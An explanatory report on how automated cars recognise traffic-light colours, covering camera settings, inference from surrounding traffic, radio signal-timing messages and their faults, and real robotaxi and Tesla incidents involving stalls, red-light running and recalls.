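ATLAS's two active cameras take their images at the same moments, so if both use very short exposures, both could capture an LED lamp during the off part of its flicker. Delaying one camera by 5 milliseconds would solve this for a lamp that pulses 100 times a second and is lit for half of each cycle, because one of the two cameras would then take its image while the lamp is on.

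Different exposures can make two images more independent. The survey describes a system that takes one image at normal exposure and another at low exposure. The lamps' hues varied much less in the darker images, which made the colours easier to separate. Another system in the survey adjusts its camera to the brightness of the upper part of the image, and reached 99.4% precision and 98.2% recall in tests by day and night. It also used tracking, so the camera settings may account for only part of that result.

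A shorter exposure can recover the colour of an overexposed green lamp even if neither the car's position nor the signal has changed. It helps little in fog, because fog mixes the same share of grey light into the lamp's colour at any exposure.

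## Reading the signal from other traffic and from radio messages

Extra cameras and stored earlier images still rely on light from the lamp, so fog or low sun can degrade both at once. A car that can't see the lamp clearly can also infer the signal's colour from how other vehicles move at the junction, or receive it by radio from the equipment that controls the lamps.

### Rules that infer the colour from traffic

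Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, built a system that checks a camera's reading of a signal against the behaviour of nearby vehicles. One neural network uses the front camera's image to determine whether a red light applies to the car. Other networks use six cameras to map the road and vehicles within about 50 metres, and to label what each vehicle is doing, such as turning left or driving straight across the junction. If at least two vehicles start the same manoeuvre close together within 20 seconds, the system records a collective behaviour.

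Logical rules then infer the colour. In plain words, the two that Kimbrell and colleagues print are:

- The light is red if the car is near a junction and the vehicle ahead of it at the signal has stopped.
- The light is red if the car is near a junction and a group of vehicles is driving straight across, but the car is not part of that group.

The group rule is based on the assumption that several drivers are unlikely to run a red light together. When the rules and the detector give different results, the system uses the result from the rules.

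The team tested this hybrid on recordings from four CARLA towns, with 100 or 200 other vehicles in each. In the table, precision and recall are for red lights. Each cell gives the detector's figure and then the hybrid's. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Recording | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | "Go" images read as red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles, rain | 48%, 85% | 66%, 93% | 14%, 99% | 10%, 10% |
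| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 76%, 84% | 50%, 64% | 41%, 73% | 13%, 13% |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 24%, 67% | 68%, 88% | 5%, 66% | 9%, 31% |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 51%, 84% | 52%, 79% | 15%, 94% | 14%, 24% |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 41%, 55% | 33%, 60% | 5%, 63% | 13%, 56% |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 26%, 81% | 82%, 92% | 10%, 84% | 9%, 30% |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35%, 41% | 68%, 71% | 8%, 21% | 8%, 18% |
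| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 63%, 69% | 30%, 54% | 12%, 32% | 13%, 13% |

In the rainy recording, the detector missed most of the red lights, but the rules recovered nearly all of them. The hybrid's published accuracy for this recording is 85%, which does not fit its precision and recall, so the correct figure is probably 95%.

Kimbrell and colleagues give only a range for the rules alone, about 70% to 95% on each measure. This range covers only images with a junction and a collective behaviour nearby, and excludes the moments just after a light turns green, before a new group has formed.

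The detector was also easy to improve on, because it found fewer than a sixth of the red lights in seven of the eight recordings. In Town 2 with 100 vehicles, the hybrid was right 67% of the time, while a program that always answered "red" would have been right 78% of the time.

### Whether the rules would release a stopped car

In the rainy case, the system missed a red light, which makes a car drive when it should stop. A car held at a green light needs the opposite correction, and nothing in the results suggests that the rules provide it. The share of "go" images that the system read as red rose in five of the eight recordings, most of all in Town 3 with 100 vehicles, and stayed the same in the other three.

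We would expect this from the printed rules, since red is the only result either can give. The 20-second window may add to the problem. If cross traffic set off 15 seconds ago and the lights have since changed, the system may still count that traffic as evidence of red.

Kimbrell and colleagues also added noise to the detector's input and ran the rules only when the detector was unusually uncertain. In four recordings, accuracy rose from 61–79% to 83–96%, and the number of false reds stayed the same in each. This version avoids the extra false reds, but the detector made at most about three false reds per recording, too few to show much about whether the rules can correct them. It also would not correct a false red that the detector was confident about, because the rules would not run.

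To release a stopped car, the system would need a rule for inferring that the light is green, for example from vehicles under the same signal starting to cross. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) uses a similar method to label nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives, marking a signal as green if vehicles are moving along the path it controls. This recovered 5.2 times as many signal states as a camera-based detector, which classified only 66.4% of the visible lights correctly. But the method counts yellow as green, and it can label a red light green when drivers are still crossing after the change. These errors matter more in a car about to enter a junction than in a dataset.

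### Empty roads, red-light runners and queues

These rules don't help a car that is alone at a junction, because it has no other traffic to observe. Kimbrell and colleagues' system finds other vehicles with cameras, so bad weather can hide them too. Vehicles are still easier to detect than lamps, as da Silva and Camargo Junior's fog test showed, and radar and lidar can also track them.

A self-driving car that infers a green light from other vehicles' movement could be wrong if a driver runs a red light. Requiring evidence from at least two vehicles helps, as does treating each vehicle's movement as uncertain evidence. *Agent-aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) takes the second approach, using a model in which drivers usually obey the law. The model estimates the signals for both roads together and gives almost no probability to changes that break the normal sequence.

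Suppose a driver waiting in the next lane sets off within five seconds of a green light 90% of the time, but only one driver in 200 sets off during five seconds of red. If red and green are equally likely beforehand, seeing that vehicle leave gives odds of 0.9/0.005, or 180 to 1, in favour of green. The probability of green is then 0.994, below the 0.999 that the self-driving car needs if entering on red is 1,000 times as bad as waiting. A second departing vehicle would raise the probability above 0.999 if its driver had checked the signal, but not if the driver just followed the vehicle ahead. If the next lane has its own green arrow, vehicles leaving it don't show that the car's own light is green.

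A queue of stopped cars is weaker evidence of a red light than its length suggests, because the whole queue may reflect one driver's reading of the light. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) includes only cars at the front of a queue in its examples of stopping at a signal, because a car further back responds to the vehicle ahead of it. If the first car wrongly detects a red light, the rule about a stopped vehicle ahead would lead every similar car behind it to infer red as well.

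Two driverless cars from the same fleet could also stop side by side at a green light. If they use the same recogniser, both may misread the lamp. If each then treats the other's stop as evidence that the light is red, neither will move. A human driver who sets off in another lane could give them evidence that it is green.

### Messages from the signal itself

A car that receives the signal's state by radio doesn't have to guess it from other traffic. The controller that switches the lamps sends their state to a roadside radio, which broadcasts it in a signal phase and timing (SPaT) message. According to *Making intersections safer with I2V communication* (2018), the message gives the current state for every approach to the junction and an estimate of when each will change. Where the signals respond to traffic, the time can only be an estimate, but a car waiting at the line mainly needs the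 current colour.

The draft American guidance, SAE International's *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2026), calls for a message every 100 milliseconds and allows at most 175 milliseconds between the command to change a lamp and the broadcast. If the controller cannot supply valid data, the radio must keep broadcasting and indicate this in the message, so that a car can distinguish a faulty junction from one that is out of range.

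The car then has to match the message to its own lane. The message lists signal groups, and a companion message called MAP describes the lanes and which group controls each one. A car in the middle of a 3.5-metre-wide lane will calculate that it is in the neighbouring lane if its position estimate is off by more than 1.75 metres towards that side, and it may then obey the wrong group. UTMS Society of Japan's *Research on the Enhancement of Technologies to Provide Traffic Signal Information* (2019) describes a different arrangement tested in Japan, in which the car stores a table that links the junction and route numbers in each message to signals on its own detailed map.

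Messages can also be false. SAE International's draft requires the operator to sign each message with a digital certificate, so that a car can check who sent it. But *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), which describes a simulator for attacks such as replayed messages and false identities, points out that authentication alone does not prevent these attacks. A faulty controller can also send the wrong colour with a valid signature.

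The Japanese design adds a check against such faults. The controller measures the voltage that drives the lamps, and the roadside radio compares that measurement with the outgoing signal data. If they disagree, the radio stops sending the data and notifies the car.

### Delays, gaps and wrong times

Japanese experiments from the same project found a delay of about 0.4 seconds, varying by about 0.1 seconds either way. *Technological Development to Provide Traffic Signal Information to Automated Vehicles*, by Hatazaki, Takayanagi and colleagues (2022), sets a stricter requirement of less than 0.3 seconds between the message and the lamp. A half-second delay hardly matters to a car waiting for green, but it matters more when green ends, because the message may still indicate green after the lamp has turned yellow.

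A trial in Utah found much larger faults. Utah DOT's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified Connected Intersections* (2025), a report for the state's transport department, describes tests on a road near Park City that already had the equipment. The team compared the broadcasts with the electrical switches that control the lamps, and found:

- gaps of up to 18.4 seconds with no broadcast, although the roadside radio had received every message
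- a delay of about six seconds inside a roadside radio
- an extra yellow phase in the messages, which the lamps never showed, when the signals gave way to a priority vehicle
- a junction where all 114 yellow phases for traffic going straight on had a wrong end time

The project did not produce the fully validated corridor it had aimed for. The remaining faults were in equipment that only the manufacturers could correct. Utah DOT also found that drawing the lanes for a MAP message by hand was very likely to introduce errors. The project developed a policy for certificates that would show whether a junction had passed validation, but nobody had put it into practice when the report came out.

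An 18-second gap in the messages could use up most of a short green phase, but it would not keep a car stopped indefinitely, because the messages resume. An error in the lane map could, because every message repeats the error.

Crowded radio channels also cause gaps in reception, but shorter ones. In a simulation in *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026), the share of signal messages that arrived fell from 61% when a tenth of cars had radios to 26% when nine tenths did. An attacker who flooded the channel reduced the share to about 18%. If losses were independent, a car with a 26% chance of receiving each message would still get at least one within two seconds 99.8% of the time. But losses can come in long runs, as they did in Utah.

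### Deployments and trials

The main limit in the United States is how few junctions are connected. The country has about 300,000 junctions with signals, according to Utah DOT. Georgia has connected more than 1,200 and has over 700 more junction and motorway installations ready, according to METRO Magazine. Its connected junctions equal about 0.4% of the national total. In Arizona, Maricopa County's transport department runs a test bed of 11 connected junctions and leads a project with a $19.6 million federal grant (MCDOT, 2025).

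A driverless bus in Japan already receives signal colours by radio. It began driverless service on a route of about 2.6 kilometres in Kashiwa-no-ha, near Tokyo, on 13 January 2026. *Long-term Commercial FOT of Automated Buses in Kashiwa-no-ha* (Hiraiwa, 2026) shows that the bus has both cameras for traffic signals and a receiver for the roadside radio. *The End of CooL4* (Tsukada and Javanmardi, 2026) reports results for a different use of roadside equipment, which is to detect pedestrians before the bus turns. In simulation with normal local traffic, this cut the time for a right turn from about 26 seconds to 21.5.

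Japan's police agency plans to provide roadside radio where automated buses need it. A separate project to send signal data over mobile networks dropped automated cars from its scope in July 2025, according to UTMS Society of Japan's *Research and development of a general traffic signal information provision platform* (2026). Some special types of signal control could not meet the carmakers' requirements under current specifications.

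An earlier Japanese trial gives a rough idea of how often cars need such help. *Implementation of FOTs in the Tokyo Waterfront Area* (2021), by the FOTs in the Tokyo Waterfront Area Consortium, covers 29,728 passages through junctions and counts 743 cases in which a signal's colour was hard to recognise. Something blocked the view in 602 of them, often because of a bend in the road, and raindrops caused nine. In one case, a lorry hid a green light from a car for four seconds. Those figures suggest rain was a minor problem in Tokyo, but they don't show how much of the driving took place in rain or how long each difficulty lasted.

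Researchers have also tested signal messages in CARLA. *LAST-V2X* (2026) reports 420 runs along a road with several junctions, and the car never entered a junction on red. On an otherwise empty road with badly timed signals, receiving the timing of every signal ahead reduced the average number of stops from 1.9 to 1.0 but saved less than a second of travel time. The experiment measured how smoothly the car drove and did not test whether a message could get a car moving after it wrongly detected a red light.

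Where traffic signals don't broadcast their timing by radio, it can be estimated from the recorded movements of many vehicles. *Traffic Signal Phase and Timing Estimation with Large-Scale Floating Car Data* (Liao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a navigation service that does this for more than two million signals in China. Over 75% of its estimates are within five seconds. An error of that size is too large for a car to set off on the estimate alone, but the car could use it to detect that it has waited longer than a normal red phase, and then ask for help.

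### When the camera and the message disagree

A short disagreement may only reflect the delay in the message. During such a disagreement, the 2019 Japanese design has the car brake gently enough not to surprise the traffic behind if the light could be green or yellow, and forbids it to enter the junction if the light could be yellow or red.

A longer disagreement means that the camera, the message or the lane match is wrong. Autoware offers three ways to choose between a camera reading and a radio message:

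| Setting | Camera red, message green | Camera green, message red |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | Unknown, so the car stops | Unknown, so the car stops |
| Higher confidence wins (default) | Depends on the confidence scores | Depends on the confidence scores |
| Message takes priority | Green | Red |

Requiring the camera and the radio message to agree protects against a false green, but it also keeps the car stopped when the camera mistakes green for red, even if the message is correct. Giving the message priority lets that car go, but a wrong message could send it through a red light. By default, Autoware accepts radio messages up to five seconds old. If yellow lasts three seconds and all signals then stay red for two, a green message sent just before the yellow could remain valid until the side road turns green.

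A better rule would take account of how often each source is wrong. Suppose again that red and green are equally likely beforehand and that the car needs odds of 1,000 to 1 before it goes. The camera reads every red lamp as red, but also reads 20% of green lamps as red in fog and 0.1% in clear weather. The message gives green, and the columns show two assumptions about how often it does so when the lamp is red:

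| Camera reading | Message wrong once in 1,000 reds | Message wrong once in 10,000 reds |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, equally likely at red and green | About 1,000 to 1 for green | About 10,000 to 1 |
| Red, in fog | About 200 to 1 | About 2,000 to 1 |
| Red, in clear weather | About 1 to 1 | About 10 to 1 |

The radio message is most useful when the camera can't detect a colour. If the camera detects red in clear weather, the car should stay stopped even if the more reliable message indicates green. In fog, that message is enough to overrule the camera. The faults in Utah show that a developer would have to measure the message's reliability at each junction before depending on it.

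With the less reliable message, a car in fog would need more evidence, which could come from a vehicle pulling away in the next lane under the same signal. The camera and message together favour green by 200 to 1, and the vehicle's departure favours it by 180 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 36,000 to 1 in favour of green, provided that the vehicle's driver did not rely on the same radio message.

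## Robotaxis that stopped at signals on public roads

Self-driving cars have stayed stopped at traffic signals on public roads for long periods, but none of the three incidents in this table is a confirmed case of a car misclassifying green as red in bad weather. Usually only the company has a record of the colour its car detected, so everyone else has to judge from videos, company statements and official reports.

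| Incident | What the signal showed | Why the cars stopped | Similarity to the simulated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuTonomy test cars in Boston, apparently late 2018 | Normal colours, in low sun | Glare hid the colour | Close, but the colour was unreadable, not wrong |
| Two Waymo robotaxis, in a video from May 2026 | Green, about ten times | Not clear from the video | Looks the same from outside |
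| Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco, December 2025 | Nothing | A power cut, then a wait for remote staff | Different cause, similar effect |

### Sun glare in Boston

nuTonomy, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested self-driving cars in Boston with safety drivers on board. Xconomy's *Self-Driving Cars in Boston Blinded by Solar Glare at Traffic Lights* describes an update that nuTonomy sent to city officials. Low evening sun had occasionally kept its cars from reading the colour of a signal.

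The cars treated every signal as red until they confirmed that it was green. A car facing a green light in strong glare would therefore have stopped and waited, as the ATLAS research car would when a signal's state was unknown.

Xconomy does not give the number of such stops or how long they lasted. The safety drivers took over whenever waiting became risky, so they may have ended some stops that would otherwise have lasted until the sun moved. nuTonomy reported no unanticipated "failures or disruptions" that quarter, which suggests that it did not count the glare problem among them.

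nuTonomy responded in several ways. It collected low-light images to improve its recognition software, changed the exposure of a camera and added glare shields. It also trained its safety drivers to expect the problem and take over early.

A glare shield helps only when the sun is outside the camera's view, because blocking the sun inside the view would also block part of the scene. For example, an evening sun straight ahead and 10 degrees up would be well inside the view of the ATLAS car's medium camera, perhaps right beside the signal.

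Xconomy reports no measurements from before and after these changes. The safety driver was the most dependable remedy, but driverless taxis do not have one.

### Two Waymo cars and ten green lights

On 20 May 2026 a woman posted a video of herself stuck behind two robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Wilson (2026) reports in *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* that she sat through ten green lights before she called 911. The cars had not moved after 50 minutes.

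Ten green phases in 50 minutes is one every five minutes, which is unusually slow for a traffic signal. With a more typical cycle of 90 to 120 seconds, ten phases take 15 to 20 minutes. Much of the wait may have come after the call, or the figures may be approximate.

Wrongly detecting a red light would explain what the woman saw, but so would wrongly detecting an obstacle, a software fault or a lost data connection. A video taken from behind the cars shows the signal but not how their software classified it.

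The 50-minute wait makes LED flicker or a sun phantom less likely as the cause, because either would normally have ended much sooner. A dirty lens or a map error could last that long, as could many faults unrelated to the signal.

If one of the two cars was behind the other, a fault in the front car alone could explain both stops. A shared cause is more likely if they were side by side, since cars from one fleet use similar software and maps.

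Whatever stopped the cars, remote staff apparently did not get them moving for 50 minutes. Fixing a recognition error would not by itself help staff get stopped cars moving sooner.

### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals on major roads. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

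According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn, but sometimes a car first asks remote staff to confirm its choice. Waymo says the power cut caused so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

Waymo wrote that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It did not publish the number of requests or the length of the waits, so the figure does not give a success rate. One long wait for every hundred successful crossings would have meant about 70 long waits.

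There was no green light to misread, so this was not a false red. Unlike the simple planners described earlier, the cars also had a rule for driving on without a green light. But that rule is safe only if the signal is dark. In fog, a car might fail to detect a red lamp, treat the signal as dark and enter the junction on red.

A confirmation request guards against that mistake. Waymo wrote that it had introduced these checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. After this power cut, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit signals more decisively.

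To see how much that information can change, suppose a car detects no lit lamp at a signal, and its recogniser misses one in 1,000 lit signals in clear weather and one in ten in fog.

| Situation | Share of signals that are dark | Odds that this signal is dark |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day, clear | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Power cut, clear | 1 in 2 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Power cut, fog | 1 in 2 | 10 to 1 |

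If the camera image shows no lit signal on a normal day, the recogniser has probably missed a working one, and the car should not treat the junction as a four-way stop. During a power cut, the same image is strong evidence that the signal is dark. In fog, the car should still request confirmation, even during a known power cut.

### How remote assistance works, and how a backlog forms

In remote assistance, staff help a car over a data link while its own software drives, for example by answering a question about the scene or approving a manoeuvre. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Robotaxi operators use remote access to varying degrees, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, and Waymo calls its remote team "fleet response".

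When a Waymo car is unsure at a dark signal, it asks staff to confirm its choice. Waymo's account of the power cut does not list what else its staff may authorise. Approving a crossing at a dark signal is a smaller intervention than overruling a car that has read the light as red, which Autoware's older design allows a remote operator to do.

A car that misreads a green light as red with high confidence may never request help from a remote operator, because nothing in that reading would trigger a request. It would need another trigger, such as a wait longer than any normal red phase or traffic moving off in the next lane under the same signal. Even then, fog or glare may hide the light from the operator too.

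If a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car passes ten signals an hour, and one signal in 1,000 leads to a request, the fleet makes ten requests an hour. At two minutes per request, three people can handle 90 an hour, so they would be idle most of the time.

If a third of the signals lose power and the cars ask for help at one dark signal in 20, the fleet sends about 170 requests an hour, 80 more than the team can answer. After two hours, 160 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait about an hour and three quarters. This estimate slightly overstates the growth of the queue, since stopped cars send no further requests, but it leaves out the cars that get stuck behind them.

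With these numbers, the team could keep up if it had twice as many people, or if the cars requested help at fewer than one in 40 dark signals. Waymo's update is meant to make these requests less frequent.

A backlog caused by dense fog would be harder to clear than one caused by a power cut, when the same answer is right at most of the affected junctions. In fog, staff have to check the current colour of each signal, and an approval could be out of date within seconds.

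The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Staff may need to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may approve a crossing for a boxed-in car while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Grouping requests by junction would avoid this, but one wrong answer could then affect several cars.

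### What a stopped car costs other people

A busy lane at a signal lets through about one vehicle every two seconds of green. If the light is green for 30 seconds in every 90, about 15 vehicles get through each cycle. A car that blocks the lane for 50 minutes could therefore delay or divert about 500 vehicles.

Stops can also lead to rear-end crashes. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to one such report, a Waymo car waiting to turn left in San Francisco in February 2026 moved forward when the light turned green, then stopped to let oncoming traffic pass. The car behind had also started moving and drove into the back of the Waymo.

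Another report to NHTSA describes a Waymo car at a signal that lets one car at a time onto a motorway. The light had turned green and the Waymo was moving forward when the car behind hit it.

Neither crash involved a misread colour, and in San Francisco the Waymo had a good reason to stop. But the reports show that drivers who expect the car in front to clear the junction can run into it when it stops. A car that moves off and stops again may be more likely to cause this kind of crash than one that never moves, because the driver behind has already started to accelerate. This risk is a drawback of the timers that make a stuck agent creep forward in CARLA.

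The most serious consequence may be the delay to emergency vehicles. In July 2026, NHTSA published a letter calling on developers of automated cars to act. Over several months, it had documented driverless cars entering active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. The letter said such scenes were not rare edge cases and called the inability to detect and respond properly to them a "functional insufficiency."

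NHTSA told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately. It said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions and would continue to use its enforcement powers. NHTSA had not specified any penalties, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reports that emergency service leaders told regulators that driverless fleets, Waymo's in particular, seemed to be "backsliding". Their complaint covers much more than stops at signals, but it includes cars that froze on active roads. Some of those cars may have been at traffic lights, though the complaint does not identify a cause.

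Crash statistics miss most of this harm. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A car that delays an ambulance for ten minutes without hitting anything would not affect that figure, and neither would one that waits at a green light until the rain stops. This is one reason such stops are hard to find in public data.

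### Tesla cars that drove through red lights

The opposite error, running a red light, led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise at all times. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These totals also include other violations, such as driving into an opposing lane.

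NHTSA had 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports involving red lights. In all six crashes, the Tesla entered the junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries. These reports don't measure how often FSD runs red lights, because many such events are probably never reported to NHTSA.

At least some of the cars had stopped completely before entering the intersection on red. They moved when they should have stayed stopped, which is the opposite of staying stopped indefinitely at a green light. The cause could be a false detection of green, a green signal for another lane, or a planning error.

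Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suggest that the problem might be repeatable. That pattern would fit a local cause, such as the position of the signals or a map error. NHTSA says Tesla has since taken action at that junction.

By December 2025, the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to include how the system classified the signal, whether the classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, how the system planned to respond, and whether the car moved off from a stop.

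Those records could show whether recognition or a later stage was at fault. The same kind of records from the two Waymo cars in the video would show whether the cars had recognized the green light correctly.

The investigation was still open in March 2026, according to the news site Electrek. It was then a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. A separate investigation, into how FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility on the road, had already reached the engineering analysis stage. NHTSA listed nine crashes in it, one of them fatal. This second investigation is more closely related to rain and fog, but it does not focus on traffic lights.

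A supervising driver can correct a false stop more easily than a false start. If the car waits at a green light, the driver can press the accelerator whenever it is safe. If the car sets off on red at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 4 metres in two seconds, so a driver who takes that long to react will already be over the stop line.

The injuries in the Tesla crashes support treating entry into an intersection on red as a much worse error than waiting at green. They do not show how much worse, because nobody has a comparable count of the harm caused by needless stops.

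### When the colour is right but the action is wrong

A police officer who directs traffic overrules the signal, so reading the colour correctly is not always enough:

| Signal | Officer's instruction | Correct action | What a car does if it follows only the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Stop | Wait | Enters the junction |
| Red | Go | Go | Stays stopped |

nuTonomy's safety drivers in Boston sometimes took over when police were directing traffic. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall over the same kind of situation. It covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, according to Rivers.

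Waymo's recalled cars could stop correctly for an officer's hand signal but might then enter the junction without permission and risk a collision, according to Jiemian News' *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on the recall notice. The recall applied to software from before an update dated 17 September.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports one collision before the recall, in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

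Claims Journal does not give the colour of the signal in that collision. If it was green, the car may have read it correctly and still gone when it should have waited. The car seems to have treated the officer's instruction as over once it could no longer see the officer. nuTonomy's cars, by contrast, waited whenever they could not see a signal's colour.

A car could avoid the error by remembering the officer's instruction for long enough. If it kept the instruction for only three seconds, as ATLAS does with signals, it would lose it when a lorry blocked the view for four seconds. If it kept the instruction indefinitely, it might wait at a green light for the officer to signal it to go, even though the officer had left while the lorry was in the way.

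Another difficulty, Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, is that the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer. In a large power cut, a car may face all of these difficulties at once. Police in San Francisco directed traffic at some of the junctions where the signals had gone dark.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier Waymo recall, issued because some cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but drove on before the lights went off. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and this seems to have made the cars leave too early.

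Waymo changed the software in late 2025, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles to determine whether the fix had failed.
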